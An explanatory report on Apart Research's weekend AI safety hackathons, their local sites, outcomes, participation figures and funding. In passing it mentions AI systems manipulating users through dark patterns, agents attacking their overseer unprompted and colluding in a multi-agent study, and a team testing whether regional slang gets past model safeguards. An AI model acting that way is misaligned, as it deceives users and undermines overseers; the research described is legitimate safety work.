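# Apart Research's AI safety hackathons and their local in-person sites

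## What are Apart's hackathons, and what does a local site do?

Apart Research is a nonprofit in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. In October 2026, its *About* page described two lines of work: a research division that studies how AI systems might manipulate people, and programmes that help researchers, engineers and other specialists carry out their own projects. People enter those programmes through a weekend research hackathon, which Apart has run since autumn 2022 and now calls a Sprint. Anyone can take part online, and many of the events also have local sites, where a student group, coworking space or small AI safety organisation hosts participants for the weekend.

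At an ordinary hackathon, programmers spend a day or two building a piece of software and then demonstrate it. Apart's hackathons keep the short deadline, the teams and the prizes, but each team submits a research report instead. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026), an account written largely by Apart's own staff, calls the result a "research MVP", after the start-up term "minimum viable product", which means the crudest version that a customer can try. Here it means a short write-up of a first version of a study, complete enough for someone else to assess, with code and data if the project has any.

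### From sign-up to prizes

Each hackathon has a topic and usually a partner that wants work done on it. Apart Research said in a November 2025 appeal for donations that partners can commission a hackathon on a subject they care about, see what ideas come in and get to know promising participants. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, obtained hundreds of test tasks this way while looking for people to hire. The organisers divide the topic into tracks, and a track may have its own sponsor. At an April 2026 event, the sponsors of the four tracks also contributed mentors and judges, according to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues.

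Signing up takes a few minutes. For Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), which ran from 6 to 8 November, registrants gave their location and links to any professional profiles. They could also add a project idea and rate their experience of AI safety on a scale starting at none. For the next event, Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), planned for 11 to 13 December, the organisers have added a referral scheme in which anyone who refers a prizewinner receives the same amount as the winner.

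Some preparation happens before the weekend. Apart Research livestreams and records its *HackTalk* series of online talks, which last 15 to 30 minutes and are followed by questions. For a January 2026 event, it scheduled one talk on the Wednesday, another on the Thursday and the keynote on the Friday morning, California time. There may also be guided brainstorming sessions. In 2025, the hosts of a Toronto site urged people to register at least a week ahead so that they could join these sessions and arrive on Saturday morning with an idea and teammates (Trajectory Labs, *Apart Research Hackathon AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*).

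Teams form at the sites, in the brainstorming sessions or on Discord, a chat platform where participants can also ask the organisers questions. A November 2022 event allowed teams of one to six people, according to its announcement, *Join the Interpretability Research Hackathon*. Apart usually gives the working time as 48 hours, but the deadline allows more. Submissions for the late 2026 events close at 11:59 p.m. on Sunday "Anywhere on Earth", the last time zone where it is still Sunday, so a team in Paris can keep writing until almost 1 p.m. on Monday. The organisers of the November 2022 event reported that participants in the previous hackathon worked 17 hours on average, and they welcomed people who could come for only part of the weekend.

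Each team then uploads a PDF with a title and a short abstract, and states whether it wants to publish the project. It can also attach code, slides or a recorded presentation. Apart said in a 2023 funding application, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, that it marks and retracts unsafe projects and had dealt with two major cases by then.

Outside judges score the reports against a fixed rubric and write comments. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight submissions to a September 2026 event. The email that came with them estimated 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written feedback, which Schipper found about right.

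The prizes are modest. The November 2022 event offered up to $1,000, and the January 2026 event had a pool of $2,000. In November 2026 the global pool was $4,000, with half for first place, or $500 each for a team of four. Apart has promised $8,000 for the December event. Teams often receive computing credits too ($400 each in January 2026). The introductions may be worth more than the money to someone hoping to enter the field. The January event offered fast-tracks to job interviews at one of the partner companies, to a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an older AI safety organisation), and to Apart's own Fellowship.

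### The stages after the weekend

In its November 2025 appeal, Apart described three stages, starting with the hackathon. Participants then turned their weekend project into a research proposal in the Studio, a four-to-six-week programme. Those who did well could move on to the Fellowship, where they spent four to six months working towards a conference paper. The Fellowship, which Apart called Apart Lab in 2023, is older than the Studio, which was added in late 2024 to make the pipeline more efficient.

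Apart says it deliberately built a funnel "with a wide entry and a narrow exit". It would rather concentrate its resources on the most promising people and projects than take everyone through every stage, and it regards stopping after a hackathon as a normal outcome. Participants who stop there still leave with some research experience and a piece of work to show. Apart also argues that a weekend lets experienced engineers and scientists try AI safety research without moving to another city or leaving their jobs, as a conventional fellowship might require.

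According to the same appeal, a new hackathon cost roughly $12,500 and had room for more than 300 people, or about $40 a head. A place in the Studio cost about $1,000 and a place in the Fellowship about $5,000. Apart can therefore afford to let almost anyone try the first stage but has to be more selective at the last. The funnel picks the right people only if a report written in a weekend is a reasonable guide to what participants could do with several months and a mentor. Apart made its case for the funnel while asking donors for money.

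Apart may since have dropped the middle stage, the Studio. Its *About* page in October 2026 mentioned only Sprints and Fellowships, and for the November and December events Apart offered selected teams the chance to continue through the Fellowship. There are now also Partnered Fellowships, for which Apart provides operations, infrastructure and computing power. Ω Labs (2026), which hosted a Montréal site that July, advertised these as the next step for top teams.

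### Who does what

Apart does the work that only needs to be done once for all sites. It sets the topic with the partner, runs the website where people register and submit, books the main speakers, recruits the judges and pays the global prizes. Each local site finds a room, usually provides food, and brings in participants from its own city or university.

This removes most of the difficulty for a small group. Renan Araujo ran a site with about 30 participants in April 2023 for Condor Camp, an organisation that looks for AI safety talent among Brazilian university students. In a comment on Apart's 2023 funding application, Araujo recalled that Condor Camp had considered running its own hackathon, but that devising good questions and finding speakers and mentors would have been too much for it. Erin Robertson, who had hosted three of the hackathons in London, similarly wrote there that the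 events let hosts offer technical content without doing much mentoring themselves. Both comments came from satisfied hosts supporting the application, and Araujo was explaining a decision to contribute to it.

The division of work between Apart and the local site varies from event to event. The Berkeley site in January 2026 added an in-person evening talk to the streamed programme. Some hosts of the June 2026 Global South hackathon found their own speakers and mentors, while the one in Santa Cruz, Bolivia, planned to stream Apart's keynotes and mentorship sessions, according to the listing for Apart Research's *Apart Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026). AI Safety México ran two sites at once for that event and supported remote participants elsewhere in the country. This took more organising but reached people whom an event in a single city would have left out. Apart has also paid part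 of the costs at some sites.

A local site also has an organiser in the room. At an early site in Budapest, newcomers rarely asked questions on Discord, so the organisers learnt to go round the teams and ask how things were going. They did not need to know the answers, since they could help someone phrase a question and pass it on to Apart's mentors.

Someone who joins from home misses this, along with the meals and the company, but otherwise gets much the same event. The talks are online, the Discord server is open to all, and remote teams submit through the same form and compete for the same global prizes. Remote participants can also team up with people in other countries, which a team working in one room usually can't do. But they have to keep themselves motivated until Sunday night, and they probably need some persistence to find a team.

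### From Alignment Jam to Sprint

The first Alignment Jam, as Apart's hackathons were then called, started on 30 September 2022, although Apart's 2023 funding application dates the series from November 2022. The organisers presented the event in *Black Box Investigations Research Hackathon* as a trial to find out whether a hackathon could produce real research results, make participants more confident as researchers, and bring people into the field on a larger scale. They asked each team for a presentation of under five minutes.

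By the November event, teams had to submit a PDF report. There were sites in London, Aarhus and Tallinn, and online participants met in GatherTown, a virtual space where users move avatars between rooms. Teams submitted at 2 p.m. Central European time on Sunday and the award ceremony began at 6 p.m., so the judges had only four hours. A governance hackathon in March 2023, where participants wrote policy proposals and didn't need to program, had 12 in-person sites. Its organisers let teams write until the early hours of Monday and moved the ceremony to Wednesday. When Apart applied for funding later that year, it counted 13 hackathons made up of more than 69 events, about five per hackathon, in over 30 locations, some of them virtual.

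In November 2025, Apart organised its largest event up to then with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Fifteen local groups took part in person. The number of sites has not risen steadily since, and seems to depend on the topic and the partner organisation. The Global South hackathon had many, the November 2026 event had a single host city, and the December 2026 event will be online only. Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon Lusaka* (2026) and the Toronto listing for the *AI Incident Response Sprint* (2026) still invited people to a "Jam Site", although the hackathons no longer use their old name. The Toronto organisers also offered a form for people who wanted someone to work with.

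Local sites vary a good deal in what they provide. In Toronto in 2025, Trajectory Labs provided a coworking room with coffee and tea, and participants bought their own meals nearby. They had to register with Apart and give Toronto as their location, which put them in touch with the local team. Trajectory Labs' *Hackathon* with Apart and the company Martian ran on the same terms.

Opening hours differ even more. AI Safety South Africa's *AISSA x Apart* (2025) in Cape Town ran for 11.5 hours, over a Friday evening screening of the keynote and two five-hour days with lunch. Apart Research's *AIxBio Hackathon 2026* (2026) in Berlin was open for 20 hours, and the Berkeley site in January 2026 for 25, with food on all three days. For the November 2025 event, BlueDot Impact's *def/acc hackathon* (2025) in London ran from Friday to Sunday, while BlueDot Impact's *DEF/ACC Hackathon* (2025) in San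 Francisco lasted one day. In Lusaka, two of the three days were virtual. Someone who attended "in person" may have done most of the work at home, so comparisons between site teams and remote teams have to allow for that.

The Los Angeles site in November 2026 held its own competition alongside the global one. Its host, AE Studio, was also a partner in the hackathon. Teams there worked on the same projects as everyone else, and Apart entered them in the global round automatically. They also gave short presentations at the site, and the audience voted for a local winner. The local prize pool was a separate $4,000, the same amount as the global pool, so a Los Angeles team could win prizes in both competitions with one report.

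## Do the local sites spread AI safety research beyond the main hubs?

Most AI safety organisations are in a few main hubs, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and people who live elsewhere often have to move before they can work with experienced researchers. Apart presents its weekend hackathons as a way round this, and local organisers can recruit people whom a nonprofit on another continent would probably never find. For a June 2026 site in Vietnam, Apart's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* listing gave the aim as "bringing the Global South into AI safety", rather than the other way round. ("Global South" loosely means the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.)

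The local sites have always included some in the main hubs. In a funding application for the first half of 2024, Apart Research reported more than 50 in-person locations and described India, Vietnam, Brazil and Kenya as "comparatively underserved". In the same sentence, it named Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge and Oxford. By early 2026, Apart Research claimed more than 200 locations on its page on Meetup, an events website, where the next event listed was in Berkeley. The number of locations is therefore weak evidence of spread, since a site in Berkeley adds as much to the total as one in Lusaka.

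The online event also reaches people in many countries without local sites. Participants in a January 2026 hackathon submitted 70 projects from 26 countries, according to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues. The case for local sites therefore depends on what they add to an event people can already join from home. There is little general research to draw on. *In-person, Online and Back Again* (2025), a study of three hackathons that combined online and in-person participation, found that earlier work had not systematically examined how organisers design such events.

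A local site could bring in people who would never have signed up alone, help them do better research, or start a group that keeps working after the weekend. It may succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, it might attract many newcomers whose reports score badly, or produce a prizewinning team that never meets again.

The best test so far is the Global South AI Safety Hackathon, which Apart ran from 19 to 21 June 2026 with support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It had 17 sites in 11 countries, all far from the main hubs, and teams submitted 216 reports. Two local hosts have published detailed accounts of the event.

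### Reaching new people

In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026), Jose Gelves describes organising the Colombian site. Gelves is a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon and started work six weeks before the event. AI agents built the website, found WhatsApp groups to contact and drafted the messages, and about 50 professors received personal emails. In the end 179 people applied for roughly 40 places. (Advertising on LinkedIn cost $180 and produced one application.)

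Gelves accepted about 60 applicants, expecting many to drop out, and 33 came on Friday. On Sunday, 24 were still working, and 12 of them stayed until 5 a.m. to finish. Of the 33 who came, 25 submitted a report, and the site produced 11 projects.

Most of these people had never done AI safety research, but Gelves gave priority to applicants who had already engaged with the field. On the application form, they described what problem they wanted to work on and how they would begin. Thirteen attendees answered a survey before the event. Two had published work on AI safety, and nine had at most taken a course or read about it, including two with no exposure at all. The site seems mainly to have given people with some interest a first attempt at research, which is useful but a smaller achievement than finding those people would have been.

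All 16 people who answered Apart's survey after the event were satisfied, and their average likelihood of recommending it was 9.3 out of 10. Ten said the weekend was at least five times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Fourteen said they were trying to move into AI safety work, a figure that Gelves advises readers to take "with a pinch of salt". The 16 were about half of those who came on Friday, and people who left early or disliked the event were probably less likely to reply. Those who said they were trying to enter the field had also just finished an exciting weekend, and may not follow through.

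Gelves reports that all 31 Colombian respondents, including those who were not at the site, were satisfied, with an average score of 9.4. In a rough comparison with people who stayed at home, being at the site made no visible difference to how much people liked the event. It may have mattered more for meeting others. Eight of the nine people who answered a separate survey about the site planned to keep collaborating with people they had met there.

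The account describes several problems. Gelves handed the opening remarks to a volunteer without reviewing the material, and both the talk and the recorded introduction that followed were poorly received. Nobody had published a list of participants and their ideas, so forming teams was confusing, and one strong participant reportedly left partly for that reason. The internet connection was unreliable, so participants used their own mobile data, and they paid for their own computing because the site had no credits. The governance mentors attended in person, but the strongest technical mentors were online, and technical teams wanted more help in the room. A national election on Sunday kept at least one accepted applicant from attending at all.

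The Mexican sites came closer to reaching complete newcomers. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 106 people registered and 65 took part (44 in Mérida, 18 in Guadalajara and 3 online). Most were students or early in their careers, and most came from two partner universities. Only a few had any informal exposure to AI safety, and none had published or done research in it.

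The organisers worked mainly in Spanish, with support in English, and believe this removed a barrier. They also held introductory talks in the months before the event and a three-hour practice hackathon on the first day. The practice session showed that many participants expected to build a product rather than do research, which gave mentors time to redirect them. Someone joining alone from home could easily have spent the whole weekend building a product.

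An earlier Brazilian site, by contrast, mainly helped keep people in the field whom another programme had already found. Condor Camp's 2023 governance hackathon kept some of the camp's former participants engaged and brought back one who had not been working on AI governance. When supporting Apart Research's funding application, Araujo recalled that this person led a team, received an honorary prize and used the project to get into a research fellowship.

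Local groups can also run a hackathon by themselves. A student group at the University of São Paulo did so in Ribeirão Preto in December 2023, with its own mentors and judges and a volunteer from a Brazilian hackathon company. *Unlocking Careers in AI Safety through Event Methodology* reports 52 registrations, 30 participants and three submissions. By comparison, Bogotá had 11 submissions from 33 people, and the Mexican sites reported 19 from 65. The events differed in too many ways to show whether Apart's involvement made teams more productive, but the Brazilian group evidently did not need Apart to attract students.

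### How the site cities scored

Gelves's account includes a table, taken from Apart's internal catalogue for organisers, of how many projects each site city placed among the best of the 216. The rows add up to 129 projects from the site cities, which leaves 87 from everywhere else. The bottom row below is the event total minus the site cities' counts, so its figures are approximate.

| Where the team was | Projects | In the top 5% | In the top 10% | In the top 20% |
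|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá site | 11 | 3 (27%) | 4 (36%) | 6 (55%) |
| The other 16 site cities | 118 | 2 (2%) | 6 (5%) | 24 (20%) |
| All 17 site cities | 129 | 5 (4%) | 10 (8%) | 30 (23%) |
| Everywhere else | 87 | about 6 (7%) | about 12 (14%) | about 13 (15%) |

Teams in the site cities placed 23% of their projects in the top 20%, against about 15% for teams elsewhere, but only 8% in the top 10%, against about 14% elsewhere. With so few projects, these gaps could easily be chance. Without Bogotá, the site cities had exactly the share of the top 20% expected if location made no difference, and about half the expected share of the top 10%.

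Apart recognised 13 projects, six as winners and seven with honourable mentions. Seven of the 13 came from site cities, slightly less than their share of submissions. Four of the six winners came from outside the site cities, including both winners for Asia-Pacific and the only one for Africa. A third Colombian team won from Cali, which had no site.

Results varied widely by city. New Delhi had the most projects, 21, but only two reached the top 20%, as did two of Bengaluru's 14. Buenos Aires placed three of its seven projects in the top 20% and Ho Chi Minh City four of its 11, while Guadalajara, Santa Cruz, Lusaka and Dodoma placed none. Several of these cities had five projects or fewer, which is too few to judge a site by.

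The table also compares working at a site with working at home only imperfectly. Locations are self-reported, and except for Bogotá, each row counts everyone who gave that city, whether or not they went to the site. According to Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* listing, the New Delhi site was open only on the Saturday, so teams there must have done much of their work elsewhere. The event pages do not establish how many people attended each site. The Da Nang page shows 16 people as having attended, but the table has one project from the city. In early June, AI Safety South Africa's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* page showed three people going to the Johannesburg site, and the city ended up with nine projects.

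Judging may have differed between regions too. According to the Bengaluru listing (Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*), reviewers would come from participants' own region. The hosts in Bogotá and Mexico recruited judges themselves. A lenient regional panel could have raised the overall ranking of every project it judged. Prizes were awarded by region, with three places for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa, so Colombia's winning all the Latin American places does not show that its teams beat the best teams in Asia.

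Scores also depend on who takes part. Someone who joins from a city without a site probably already has an interest in the field, so a site that recruits newcomers should, if anything, get lower scores. Bogotá instead accepted about a third of its applicants, based on their ideas and previous engagement. Gelves thinks applicants' answers to the question about project ideas predict the quality of a submission better than credentials do. That is plausible, but a site that selects well will get good scores even if the weekend adds nothing.

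Mexico shows the other side of this trade-off. Montalvo and colleagues report one project in the top 20% and four in the top half, which they call notable for people with almost no experience. They count 19 projects, but the table lists only nine from Mérida and five from Guadalajara. Some teams may have given other locations, though only three participants were online. Average results for 19 projects would have been about four in the top 20% and nine or ten in the top half, so the Mexican teams did well below average, as one might expect of beginners. One of their projects, on how a middle power might protect its sovereignty over AI, still won a place in Apart's Fellowship.

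A common ranking also leaves out local knowledge, which is one of the better reasons for wanting research from more places. One of the winning Bogotá teams compiled a dataset of attacks by illegal armed groups in Colombia using modified commercial drones. Another team there built a test for bias in AI systems used in transitional justice, which deals with abuses after a conflict. In Mexico, one team tested whether regional Spanish slang could get past a model's safeguards. Researchers in Berkeley could study these subjects, but they would be less likely to think of them and would lack much of the local knowledge. For this kind of work, a site can be worthwhile even if its teams don't outscore those elsewhere, as long as someone continues the project.

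### Leaving a lasting group

The hosts wrote their accounts soon after the event. By 20 July, when Gelves wrote, the Bogotá group had held a picnic, offered participants one-to-one conversations and started sharing entry-level opportunities on WhatsApp. One of the speakers was discussing a research group on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted. Nine of the 16 survey respondents were continuing their project or starting related work. In Mexico, several research centres and the Jalisco state government had engaged with the organisers' work by early August. These signs are promising, but they mostly show activity and interest rather than research.

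Older groups give a better idea of what can last. The Hanoi AI Safety Network began as a two-person reading group and hosted a site for Apart's agent security hackathon (*Apart Lab's Agent Security Hackathon*, 2024). The network's *We are officially wrapping up our second AI safety intro fellowship*, written at the end of its first year, lists 21 graduates of its introductory courses, eight hackathon projects, including one first-place winner, and four research fellows at Apart. The group was also looking for a new leader because the existing one was leaving for a research fellowship, an example of how a programme that helps talented people advance can leave a small group without the person holding it together.

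Activity in Vietnam continued in June 2026, when a group called AnToàn.AI hosted a site in Hanoi, according to its *Global South AIS Hackathon* listing, and another in Ho Chi Minh City. Participants in Hanoi, Ho Chi Minh City and Da Nang produced 17 projects in total.

Cape Town had an established host as well. AI Safety South Africa had already run several sites there, and its event pages listed 5 people for the *AISSA x Apart Research Sprint* in July 2025, 13 that November and 2 for the event that began in late January 2026. In June the city had 14 projects. In between, the group finished running a three-month research programme for 10 fellows, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*). The group had other work and other funders besides the hackathons, and there is no sign that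 the hackathons created it.

The same is true of Buenos Aires, whose group, BAISH, is Gelves's model. BAISH reports in a funding application, *Help the Argentinian AI Safety community grow*, that it helped at least five members into full-time AI safety jobs and 20 into outside fellowships and training programmes. Its main activities, which do not include hackathons, are courses, monthly social events that usually draw 50 to 80 people, and an in-person research fellowship. BAISH's record suggests that lasting results come from a steady programme between events, and an occasional hackathon can supply recruits for it.

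Gelves concludes that organisers' time limited Bogotá, rather than talent or money. The weekend cost about $3,430, or $104 for each of the 33 attendees, and Apart paid about $3,030 of it. Nearly half went on food, while renting a house for three nights cost only $528. In Mexico, where universities and the state government provided free venues, the cost was about $35 per person. Neither figure includes the organisers' labour or Apart's central costs.

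That labour was considerable. Gelves did most of the organising on nights and weekends around a full-time job. The Mexican team met weekly for three months to prepare, and its event had 6 organisers, 12 speakers, 12 judges, 6 mentors and 6 volunteers. BAISH was asking for about $3,000 a month for each full-time senior post. At that rate, six weeks of half-time work would add about $2,250 to the cost of a site like Bogotá, bringing the total to about $170 per person. That would still be cheap for a weekend of research training, but keeping someone on for a year would cost about ten times as much as the event.

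BAISH's experience partly supports Gelves. It has 16 volunteers, each with limited hours, and says it lacks both time and seniority. Both groups were asking for money to pay organisers, so they had a reason to name a lack of organisers' time as the problem. The 179 applicants in Bogotá show plenty of interest, but not that all of them could do good research with the help available. The teams there were also short of experienced technical mentors, and Gelves says that Colombia's best technical researchers in the field mostly live abroad. A paid organiser could keep a group meeting and book more mentors online, but would not quickly produce senior researchers in Bogotá.

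Nor can a local group count on Apart for a regular event to host, since some hackathons have few sites or none.

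## How many people take part, and what has come of it?

Apart Research has published running totals for its hackathons since 2023, often while asking for money. The table includes figures from an appeal in mid-2025, when Apart was close to running out of funds. Apart usually rounds its totals down and adds a plus sign, so the ratios in the last column are approximate.

| Date | Where Apart gave the figures | Hackathons | Participants | Projects | Participants per project |
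|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Funding application | 13 | 900 | 168 | 5.4 |
| Around the start of 2024 | Funding application | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | 6.0 |
| Mid-2025 | Urgent appeal | 42 | 3,500 | not given | |
| November 2025 | Appeal for donations | 45 | 5,000 | 485 | 10.3 |
| October 2026 | *About* page | 50+ | 8,700 | 1,700 | 5.1 |

Up to November 2025, these totals work out to about ten participants per report. Since then Apart has added 3,700 participants and about 1,200 reports, or about three participants per report. The count of 485 reports was probably already out of date, though teams may instead have become much better at finishing.

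In its November 2025 appeal, Apart Research listed the totals under a heading that covered the period to June 2025, with a note that it had updated them in November. It seems to have updated only some of them. The number of participants, 5,000, was 1,500 higher than in the mid-2025 appeal, but the numbers of fellows (105) and peer-reviewed papers (22) were the same. Apart's impact page had paired the same 485 reports with 3,000 participants, about six per report, much as in 2023. The 5,000 may also have included the 1,000 or more people in a hackathon on the weekend of the appeal, who had not yet submitted anything. If the 485 reports belong with the 3,000 participants, there have been a little under five participants per report since then, and most of the apparent change disappears.

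### Who counts as a participant?

The ratio also varies a lot between events. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*, Apart's account of a 2024 hackathon on business ideas, gives 101 sign-ups and 11 final entries. *Finding deception in language models* gives 189 "participants" and 21 entries for another event that year. In January 2026, more than 500 participants produced the 70 projects that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues describe. The September 2026 hackathon on responding to AI incidents had 971 sign-ups and 234 entries, about four sign-ups per entry. Schipper says it drew so many entries because it required no background in incident response.

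Apart's participation figures do not always count the same people. For a December 2022 event, Apart reported 11 projects by 34 participants, counting only people who submitted something. Its later figures look more like sign-ups, and many people who sign up never come. Of the 106 people who registered with AI Safety México in June 2026, 65 took part. In Bogotá, Gelves counted 33 people on the first day and 25 who submitted a report.

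Team sizes give a rough estimate of how many people have submitted reports. The December 2022 teams averaged three people and the Bogotá teams a little over two. At two to three people per report, 1,700 reports would list about 3,400 to 5,100 names, compared with 8,700 participants. Some people are counted more than once, since several of Apart's supporters mention having done more than one hackathon. The number of different people who have finished a project is probably well below 5,000, though still large for a field as small as AI safety.

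Even the number of hackathons is uncertain. Apart Research's total rose by three between mid-2025 and November 2025, but Apart mentioned five hackathons since June in its November appeal. It counted 55 "events" on its Meetup page around January 2026, but claimed only "50+" hackathons in October.

The same Meetup page gives a figure of more than 200 locations. Apart had claimed more than 30 in 2023 and more than 50 from early 2024 to mid-2025, so the number would have quadrupled in about half a year. Apart's largest event in that time had 15 local groups. It seems more likely that Apart changed how it counts locations. In 2023, Apart reported about five local or virtual events per hackathon. At that rate, 45 hackathons would make about 240 such events, so the 200 may include the same site each time it took part. It could also include places from which people joined online. Either way, it is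 not a count of cities with an active local group.

### From a weekend to a publication

The clearest case of a hackathon leading to published work is a 2023 event on multi-agent safety, which concerns what can go wrong when several AI systems interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation organised it with Apart to gather material for a report. More than 150 people signed up, and teams submitted 21 projects. According to Apart Research, two of the projects led to papers at workshops of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and two contributed to the foundation's report. It is generally easier to get a paper into a workshop than into the main conference. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, wrote that the organisation had gone smoothly despite tight deadlines and that far more people took part than expected.

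*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways groups of AI agents can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and illustrates them with real events, earlier research and new experiments. An appendix describes three case studies, in which AI systems fail to coordinate while driving, false or biased information spreads through a network of AI systems, and agents attack their overseer without being told to. The hackathon's two contributions are probably among these, although the connection rests on Apart's own account. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier of Apart was also one of the report's organisers, and Apart's co-founder, Esben Kran, was a minor contributor.

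At most four of the 21 projects went into a workshop paper or the report. That is a respectable result for a weekend, especially since the foundation had a use for the results before the event began. Apart Research also cited the report in the background material for its November 2026 hackathon on swarms of AI agents.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page, some of the teams in a 2024 competition to build cooperative AI agents had met at a second hackathon that the foundation ran with Apart earlier that year. This evidence is useful because it comes from Apart's partner and because such an outcome would not be counted in Apart's totals.

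Alex Foote, a data scientist, took part in an early hackathon on interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), and Apart helped turn the project into a 2023 publication at ICLR, another major machine learning conference. Erin Robertson, the London host, reported that OpenAI had cited one local team's work on its blog. After the January 2026 hackathon on manipulation by AI, the organisers invited the top teams to present posters at a workshop in Paris in February.

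It is harder to say how many papers began at a hackathon. Apart gave the same total of 22 peer-reviewed papers in mid-2025, in November 2025 and around January 2026. That number was probably out of date too, since the November appeal also reported a paper at the main NeurIPS conference and several at its workshops since June. By October 2026 Apart reported more than 60 "publications in AI safety", but no longer said that they were peer-reviewed. The new total may include preprints or other reports, so it does not show that the number of peer-reviewed papers nearly tripled.

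Neither total separates hackathon projects from research that started in the Fellowship or among Apart's staff. Apart's most prominent paper is DarkBench, a test of whether language models use "dark patterns", or manipulative design tricks, on users. ICLR selected it in 2025 for an oral presentation, which only a small fraction of papers receive. Apart presents DarkBench as its own research and does not trace it to a hackathon. In the November appeal, Apart also highlights its critique of Meta's cybersecurity tests, describing it as work that established the core team's expertise. Both projects therefore provide little evidence of what a weekend event can produce.

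Even when a paper began at a hackathon, most of the work usually came later. Teams formed and found an idea over the weekend, then developed it through months of supervised work in the Fellowship. In a testimonial that Apart Research published, an undergraduate with little academic experience credited the organisation with helping to turn a rough weekend report into a polished paper.

### Jobs and career plans

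By November 2025, Apart had counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations, up from 26 in mid-2025. The best example from the hackathons is Sami Jawhar, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics. In March 2024 he took part in an event with METR, which let METR see how he worked before offering him a job. He then joined METR's technical staff, largely because of the hackathon according to Apart, and also contributed to a research project in Apart's lab.

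Most of the other success stories in the appeal involve more than a hackathon. Philip Quirke went from an IT career with no AI experience to leading safety research at Martian, and calls the whole experience at Apart a transformation. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that Apart's Fellowship had saved one and a half to two years. Cameron Tice, who founded the AI safety organisation Geodesic Research, gives the hackathon more credit and dates the change to applying for one.

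Apart does not say how many of the 30 people placed had been fellows. If all of them had, they would make up 29% of its 105 fellows, which would be impressive. Thirty is 0.6% of its 5,000 hackathon participants, which would not be surprising even if the hackathons had no effect, since they attract people who already want to work in the field. Some employers on Apart's lists are not AI safety organisations, and in 2023 Kran included jobs at Apart itself among the results.

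The true number could also be higher than 30. When Yashvardhan Sharma, a donor, suggested in 2023 that Apart follow participants' careers, Kran replied that Apart had lacked the capacity to track everyone and that its data were "not comprehensive". The career data are weakest for people at local sites. Apart acknowledged in 2025 that it had collected limited data on them, but organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had told it of several career changes, which it expected to add to those it had described. It said it was working on better tracking.

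Apart has also surveyed participants. After one of the first hackathons, in 2022, *Results from the language model hackathon* reported an average rise of 12.5% in how likely participants thought they were to work in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Later surveys found an average rise of 9.15 percentage points in the probability of an AI safety career. Participants rated their likelihood of recommending the hackathons at 8.6 or 8.7 out of 10, and 80% said the weekend was at least twice as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

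These answers probably overstate the effect. If a rise of 9.15 points were accurate for the first 1,248 participants, about 114 more people from that group would eventually enter AI safety because of the hackathons. Almost two years and several thousand participants later, Apart knew of 30 placements from all its programmes. Poor tracking explains some of the difference, and some participants were still students. But enthusiasm straight after the weekend probably also inflated the answers, as it did in Bogotá. Apart published the averages without saying how many people had answered.

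The larger problem is that Apart has no comparison group. Someone who spends a weekend writing about AI safety might well have taken a course or applied for a fellowship anyway. Testimonials can't rule this out, though they can show how a hackathon helps. Lucie Philippon, for example, wrote during the 2025 fundraising campaign that hackathon reports had been her first publications. A fairer test would compare participants with people who wanted to attend but couldn't. The online event turns nobody away, but a local site with too few places could choose among suitable applicants by lottery and check on both groups a year later.

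### What an event costs

The hackathons can be worthwhile even if they change few careers, because they are cheap. Apart estimates that an event with at least 300 people costs $12,500, which is in line with its other figures. In 2023 it asked for $50,000 to run five hackathons, including $35,000 for a project manager and $10,000 for prizes. In mid-2025 it offered donors three hackathons for $50,000, or almost $17,000 each. With five participants per report, a 300-person event would produce about 60 reports at roughly $200 each.

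Apart also says that it could take two or three times as many participants at little extra cost. This is plausible for an online event, although more reports would require more judges. The estimate probably leaves out most spending on local sites, since Apart paid about $3,000 towards Bogotá alone. It also leaves out the Studio and the Fellowship, which a project needs to become a paper through Apart. Apart quoted these prices to donors, and they may not cover a full share of its staff and overheads.

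### The 2025 funding crisis

Apart's events cost little each, but the organisation was not financially secure. In mid-2025, it announced that its funding would run out in June and asked for $954,800 to cover a year. Nearly three quarters of this was to pay eight full-time staff. With $238,700 it could continue its research and events for three months, but with only $120,000 it would have to cut staff and all its programmes. It had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months. An early version of the appeal listed the sources as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders in the field.

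The sudden appeal puzzled some supporters. Someone who had taken part in a hackathon and later donated about $300 posted a question titled *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, and Kran replied at length. Apart had been confident of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, another funder of AI safety work, because it had done better than expected with the previous one. Kran said that the fund's reviewer had rated the application second-highest of those they handled, but that the fund was too short of money to make a grant of that size. Kran denied a commenter's suggestion that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support. Open Philanthropy had made a few smaller grants, and Apart found it hard to understand why it would not pay for more growth.

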